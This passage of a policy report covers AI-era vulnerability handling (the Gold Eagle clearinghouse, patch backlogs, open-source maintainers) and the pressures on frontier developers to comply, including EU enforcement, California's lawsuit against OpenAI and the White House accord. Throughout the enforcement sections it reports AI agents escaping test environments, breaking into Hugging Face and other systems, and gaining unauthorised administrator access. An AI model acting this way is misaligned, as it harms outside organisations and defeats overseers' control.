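Executive Order 14409 also told the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, with help from the NSA, CISA and volunteers from industry. The administration launched it on 14 July, 12 days late, under the name Gold Eagle. It is supposed to work as follows:

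1. **Finding.** Participants coordinate their scans so that they don't all search the same program. Officials also plan to hunt for flaws with closed models such as Mythos.
2. **Checking.** Software takes in reports, removes duplicates and tests whether the flaws are real. Reports that meet the standard go to VINCE, an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon University where researchers and software makers deal with vulnerabilities confidentially.
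3. **Ranking.** Engineers from government and industry decide which flaws are most urgent.
4. **Fixing and distributing.** The engineers help to repair the flaws, and the clearinghouse passes patches and advice to agencies, software makers and operators of critical infrastructure.

At the launch, the White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had begun taking in and prioritising vulnerabilities. Officials were still building a way to distribute the findings without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. A month later, CISA and the Treasury released the software for the checking stage (ExecutiveGov, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). None of these announcements gave the number of vulnerabilities fixed, so it is hard to tell whether the clearinghouse has made anyone safer.

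Outside experts think the last stage is the most promising. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the security company Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that informing people about a vulnerability and what to do about it is an important job for the government. The government also knows which industries interest foreign hackers, and a software maker may not.

They are more doubtful about the other stages. Gold Eagle can coordinate only its own participants, and researchers elsewhere will keep scanning whatever they choose. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Katie Moussouris argues that no single patching order from a central body can be right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. She also told Cybersecurity Dive that the Carnegie Mellon team lacks funding for enough analysts, and that a central store of unpatched flaws is a "juicy target".

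Companies may not want to contribute. American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* points out that the Treasury has promised banks to keep the results of their security scans private and away from regulators, which is hard to reconcile with a clearinghouse designed to share findings across government. A 2015 law protects companies from some lawsuits for sharing information about cyber threats, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026. At the launch, an official said Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress did not renew the law.

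The Linux Foundation, Chainguard, and IBM with Red Hat all started rival private projects in the summer. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security firm Corridor, sees no need for the government to step in and would rather it restored CISA's staff and partnerships.

### Who can patch in three days?

Finding and ranking flaws helps an organisation only if it can then install the fixes. According to the security company Phoenix Security, Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. These flaws matter most, and the fall came before most of this year's increase in patches.

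Much of the delay comes from testing and scheduling. A hospital has to check that an update won't disrupt its patient records, then find a time when doctors can work without them. A large bank can keep a copy of its systems for testing and pay people to work at night, but a rural hospital with two technicians probably can't. In Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives*, the former FBI official Tonya Ugoretz warned that Gold Eagle could send such organisations more findings than they have the staff to act on. The June order told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Models could speed up some of the testing, but someone would still have to approve interrupting the service to install an update.

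Organisations can save time by installing patches with less testing. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install security patches written by AI agents before its engineers finish reviewing them. The risk of a faulty patch may be worth taking on a public web server under attack but not on a machine that controls drug doses.

Patching quickly can even let an attacker in if the update has been tampered with. In November, somebody inserted a program that steals login details into two releases of Microsoft's official toolkit for building AI agents. Some developers therefore advise waiting before installing new versions of software components, so that others have time to spot malicious code. LWN describes one such proposal, whose author estimates that a short wait cuts exposure to these attacks by 80–90%. An organisation can follow both kinds of advice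 by delaying ordinary updates and quickly installing only fixes for serious vulnerabilities, as long as it can tell which are which.

### Equipment that cannot be patched

Some equipment never gets patched. Its maker may have stopped supporting it or gone out of business, or it may be a custom-built industrial system that the operator can't shut down to update. The Five Eyes agencies call unsupported systems "strategic liabilities" and want leaders to address them. In November the firewall maker SonicWall urged customers to replace its sixth-generation firewalls immediately, but a firewall is much cheaper to replace than a hospital scanner or a water plant's control system.

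Operators that have to keep such equipment can make it harder to reach. A hospital could put an old scanner on a separate network that connects only to the computer storing its images. CSA Singapore recommends that systems which cannot support multi-factor authentication accept connections only from a list of approved addresses. An intruder who took over the image computer could still reach the scanner, so isolation delays an attack but does not fix the scanner's vulnerabilities.

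Even supported equipment may have flaws in parts that owners rarely update. In October, researchers disclosed a 16-year-old flaw in the start-up software of most servers. An attacker can exploit it while a machine loads its operating system over a network (Hackaday). Many manufacturers build on the same code, and each presumably has to issue its own fix.

### The volunteers who write the patches

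Companies and governments rely heavily on open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Volunteers maintain most of it, and they have to write a patch before anyone else can install it. AI has greatly increased the number of flaws people report to them.

At first many of the reports were worthless. Maintainers complained in March of AI-written messages that lacked detail or described no real error, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). The reports have since become much better, which in some ways makes them harder to handle because maintainers cannot simply delete them. Valsorda (2026) argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that the hard part is now deciding which potential flaws matter. When he led security for the Go programming language, he taught new colleagues that they owed every report a prompt answer.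 He no longer believes this, since maintainers and attackers can both get the same findings by running a model themselves. The maintainers of curl, the data-transfer program, stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month.

Moussouris reports that only 97 of the nearly 1,600 valid flaws on Anthropic's public list had a patch when Gold Eagle launched. Anthropic had fallen behind in updating the list, so more flaws may have been patched, but the backlog was large enough that finding flaws faster would not have helped much.

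Funding would help some open-source projects. Moussouris wants governments to fund maintainers and to require companies that profit from open-source components to contribute. But Russ Allbery (2026), a volunteer maintainer, wrote to a security mailing list in July that many of his peers already have full-time jobs and no spare time for paid work, and that nobody is offering them enough to quit those jobs. He thinks urgent security work is making open-source maintenance less enjoyable as a hobby, and that shaming volunteers into doing more will make them avoid the work. He expects large projects with corporate backing to be fine, but has no solution for small ones, which usually depend on one person.

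## What makes developers comply, and how well the guidance works

AI developers and the volunteers who maintain open-source software can legally ignore most official security guidance. A company might still follow it to avoid a fine, win a government contract, get insurance, defend itself in court or keep a public promise. Regulators and state governments began to press frontier developers hard only in the second half of 2026. By early December, no developer was publicly known to have paid a penalty over a model's hacking or the security of its weights.

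| Source of pressure | Maximum penalty | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Requests for information |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No known penalty |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation, plus profits from the misconduct | A lawsuit against OpenAI |
| White House accord with six companies | None | Milestones from 31 December 2026 |

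### Fines under the EU AI Act

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. A fine can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is therefore €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover, and €15 million, or 15% of turnover, for a company with €100 million.

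The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how officials may use these powers. Officials can require access to a model's source code and weights, and tell the provider to switch off logging that would show what they looked at. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding, before opening formal proceedings. A company facing a fine has at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings.

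So far the Commission has mostly requested information. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received requests, so Mondaq's date of 29 August for the first ones must be wrong. Many of the requests were about copyright and training data, not security. According to Mätzler, developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

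OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about their agents' break-ins. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission also asked both companies how many incidents had happened, whether they affected the EU, what the companies had changed, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

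Those proceedings may depend on whether the Act covers models that are still being tested, since it exempts research. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, argue that the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. A Commission spokesman replied that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Another possible argument is that the break-ins reveal a failure to assess risk properly.

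If the Commission is wrong, its strongest powers begin only after the stage at which the summer's best-known break-ins happened. But OpenAI's case for the exemption has a weakness, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face used GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had begun releasing in June, as well as a more capable unreleased model.

The AI Office is also small, with about 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gave an earlier total of 140, with 40 working on AI safety. In July the EU announced another 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). It took the EU months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the American export-control orders. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, campaign groups and researchers point out that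 the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

Employees may be the best check for now, because an engineer may know that a test environment is leaky long before a regulator does. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers to report violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

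Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for strong enforcement, told Soares in July that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Four months in, the Commission has asked for information but has not yet punished anyone.

### California's SB 53 and the lawsuit against OpenAI

Under SB 53, a large developer can face a civil penalty for failing to publish the required documents, report a serious incident or follow its own safety framework. Only the state's attorney general can bring the case. A single maximum penalty is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue. Because the act lets the state enforce safeguards that a company chose for itself, the company's lawyers have a reason to keep the framework vague.

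When California did take a frontier developer to court, it relied on older law. On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July break-in at Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims:

- **Unfair competition.** California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission.
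- **Public nuisance.** A public nuisance affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

Neither claim requires the state to prove harm on the scale that SB 53 defines as a catastrophe, which may be why Bonta chose them.

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's agents took non-public data from Australian government websites in June and gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but that does not mean there were 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

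California wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 for each violation. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe only $200,000. If it instead counted a hypothetical million customers misled by OpenAI, the figure would be $2.5 billion. A court order could matter more than the money, because the state also wants to force OpenAI to install monitoring and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

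OpenAI's spokesman said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. Other companies have disclosed similar incidents, but that could equally be a reason to sue them. No court has ruled on the allegations.

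Pennsylvania has also joined a group of states pressing OpenAI about the same incident, according to its Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September is two pages long. It commits each company to four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

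1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that it does not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

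The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. Its text leaves open a later law: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

On 3 December the administration and the companies set dates, which CNA (2026) reported.

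| Date | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how it will set up controls against unexpected access to other systems |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for its controls, and "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the promise easier to check, because a company either has an auditor on 1 January or does not. But a company can meet that deadline without passing an audit. The minimum standards are due a month after that deadline, so an auditor who starts promptly may have no finished standards to check against. Each company also writes its own standards.

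The four layers and the milestones do not require a company to publish its auditor's findings, and they do not define "independent". By contrast, when the Commission appoints an outside expert to test a model in Europe, it must consider whether that expert had a contract with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop frontier models, have not signed the accord.

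The accord could still have legal consequences. California's lawsuit, which accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety, could serve as a model for deceptive-practices claims against signatories that break the accord. If a company announced an audit and then ignored the results, a state attorney general could use that as evidence.

### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised that models would undergo outside testing "where appropriate" and that they would share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

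The Call has no deadlines and no common limits on risk. A company can decide that outside testing is not appropriate for a particular model and still comply. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The shared alerts are probably the most useful part, because an agent that escapes in one country can easily attack a company in another. Their value will depend on how quickly the signatories send them.

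### Contracts, insurance and reasonable care

A government can refuse to buy from a company that it has no power to regulate. FedRAMP's patching rules for cloud services already work this way. A similar rule for AI models would bind only developers that want government business. It would also do little about models that are still in development and not yet for sale.

Insurers could have a similar effect. A cyber insurer can refuse to cover a firm that lacks multi-factor authentication, or charge it more, and has a financial reason to check the firm's security. But insurers need past claims to estimate future losses, and few claims involve AI agents. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them offer policies that exclude AI-related liabilities. An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to inspect for it.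 No insurer is publicly known to have made a frontier developer change its security.

Guidance can also matter in a negligence case, where a court decides what a reasonably careful company would have done. American courts sometimes use Judge Learned Hand's 1947 test, under which a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm, including harm to other people.

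Suppose a developer could properly isolate a test environment for $2 million, and that without this isolation there is a 5% chance that agents will escape and do $100 million of damage. The expected damage is $5 million, which is more than the precaution would cost, so skipping it would be careless. Official guidance helps the injured party because the developer can hardly argue that a measure was unknown or impractical after three government agencies recommended it.

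National Law Review expects courts to use the October 2026 practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA in this way, but no court is known to have done so yet. The Hugging Face break-in would be a poor first case because it happened three months before the practices were published. The 2023 Guidelines would fit that case better, since they already recommended that providers restrict the actions an AI system can trigger.

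### Has guidance changed what companies do?

No published study compares how often AI developers suffer thefts, break-ins or uninstructed actions with and without the official guidance. Researchers have instead scored what companies publish.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used a detailed scoring scheme to compare the public disclosures of 16 companies with the eight promises that leading companies made to the Biden administration from 2023. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Because the scores were based on public disclosures, a company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it would also score zero.

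*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Most of the policies lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk and did not say which abilities would make the company pause development. The study came from SaferAI, which campaigns for stronger enforcement. It assessed only documents, so a company could raise its score by improving its written policy without changing what it does.

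Both studies are also older than the events of 2026, including OpenAI's pause in training in August.

Signing the EU Code of Practice did not prevent the summer's break-ins. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all signed it, and all three later disclosed that their agents had entered other organisations' systems. Meta had not signed, and it also disclosed an incident. Four companies are too few to tell whether signing made such incidents rarer. Companies that look harder for incidents also find more of them, so the most careful developer could report the most incidents.

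In August, METR published an independent account of how the agents behaved in the Hugging Face attack. Such a report can explain one failure in detail, but METR was not checking whether OpenAI had followed any government's guidance.

The closest thing to evidence about outcomes comes from ordinary cybersecurity. The British government reports that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. Firms that get the certificate are probably more careful in other ways, so the controls may explain only part of the difference. A fairer test would compare suppliers that needed the certificate to win a contract with similar suppliers that did not. Only about 3% of businesses in the government's 2024 survey of security breaches reported following the scheme.

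### Binding rules, voluntary standards or liability

The Trump administration's case against licensing starts from competition with China. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 described a race for global dominance, and the White House thought a hands-off policy would best help the United States win, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Waiting for a permit could delay an American model for months while a Chinese rival released one freely. The White House has since proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. Supporters of voluntary standards add that agencies can revise a guideline much faster than a legislature can amend a law, which matters when models' abilities double within months.

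The race is also a reason to require good security. A country that is ahead loses much of its lead if a rival steals its best model, and a company that pays for strong defences is at a disadvantage against competitors that do not. Requiring the same security of every company would remove that disadvantage, at least among American companies.

AI companies face a similar problem with the pace of development, because one that slows down alone risks losing customers and researchers to competitors. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that in September, Anthropic's chief executive argued for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Soares that even the labs' staff feel powerless to control the pace.

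The administration's argument is also mainly about permits, which binding rules do not have to include. The EU AI Act and SB 53 impose duties and let a regulator or attorney general act on breaches, but neither requires a frontier developer to get government approval before releasing a model. A legislature could also make protecting model weights a legal duty and leave the technical details to a standard that engineers could update every year.

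OpenAI has asked for federal requirements. Its blueprint includes evaluations for severe risks, transparency reports that outsiders can compare, third-party audits, and making government purchases conditional on safety requirements. The Los Angeles Times reported that the company's leaders have also compared AI safeguards to better roads and the enforcement of seat-belt and traffic laws. The comparison suggests support for binding rules, since seat-belt laws are compulsory.

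The most damaging criticism of the blueprint is a practical one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that its obligations have to be met in order, and that the most important ones depend on steps OpenAI left unstated. Audits, for example, depend on common tests, because auditors cannot compare two companies' cyber risks if each company uses its own. A law passed now might therefore create a lot of paperwork before it improved security much. That is a reason to start with requirements that auditors can already check, such as limits on who can copy the model weights and on internet access from test environments.

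The third approach is to let companies choose their precautions and make them pay for any harm. Regulators then do not have to predict which measures will work. But a victim has to find out whose agent broke in, and may then struggle to establish who is responsible. The EU has shelved proposed rules that would have made it easier to hold AI providers accountable for harm. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told AFP that if a model hacks a website after its developer has sold it, "we don't know" who is ultimately responsible.

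Liability also becomes a weaker incentive as the possible damage grows. Suppose a company worth $10 billion faces a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. Society's expected loss is $1 billion, but the company can lose no more than it has, so its expected loss is only $100 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $200 million on a precaution that removed the risk. Compulsory insurance would reduce this problem if insurers were willing to sell enough cover.

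This is a good argument for imposing binding security duties on the few companies that train frontier models before harm occurs, with liability as an addition. It is much weaker for a shop with a chatbot, which can usually pay for the damage it might do and would find compliance costs harder to bear.

*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Penalties would be up to $250,000 per violation per day, so a 60-day violation could cost up to $15 million. Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. A bill would still need either the signature of a president who thinks AI companies should police themselves or enough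 votes to override his veto.
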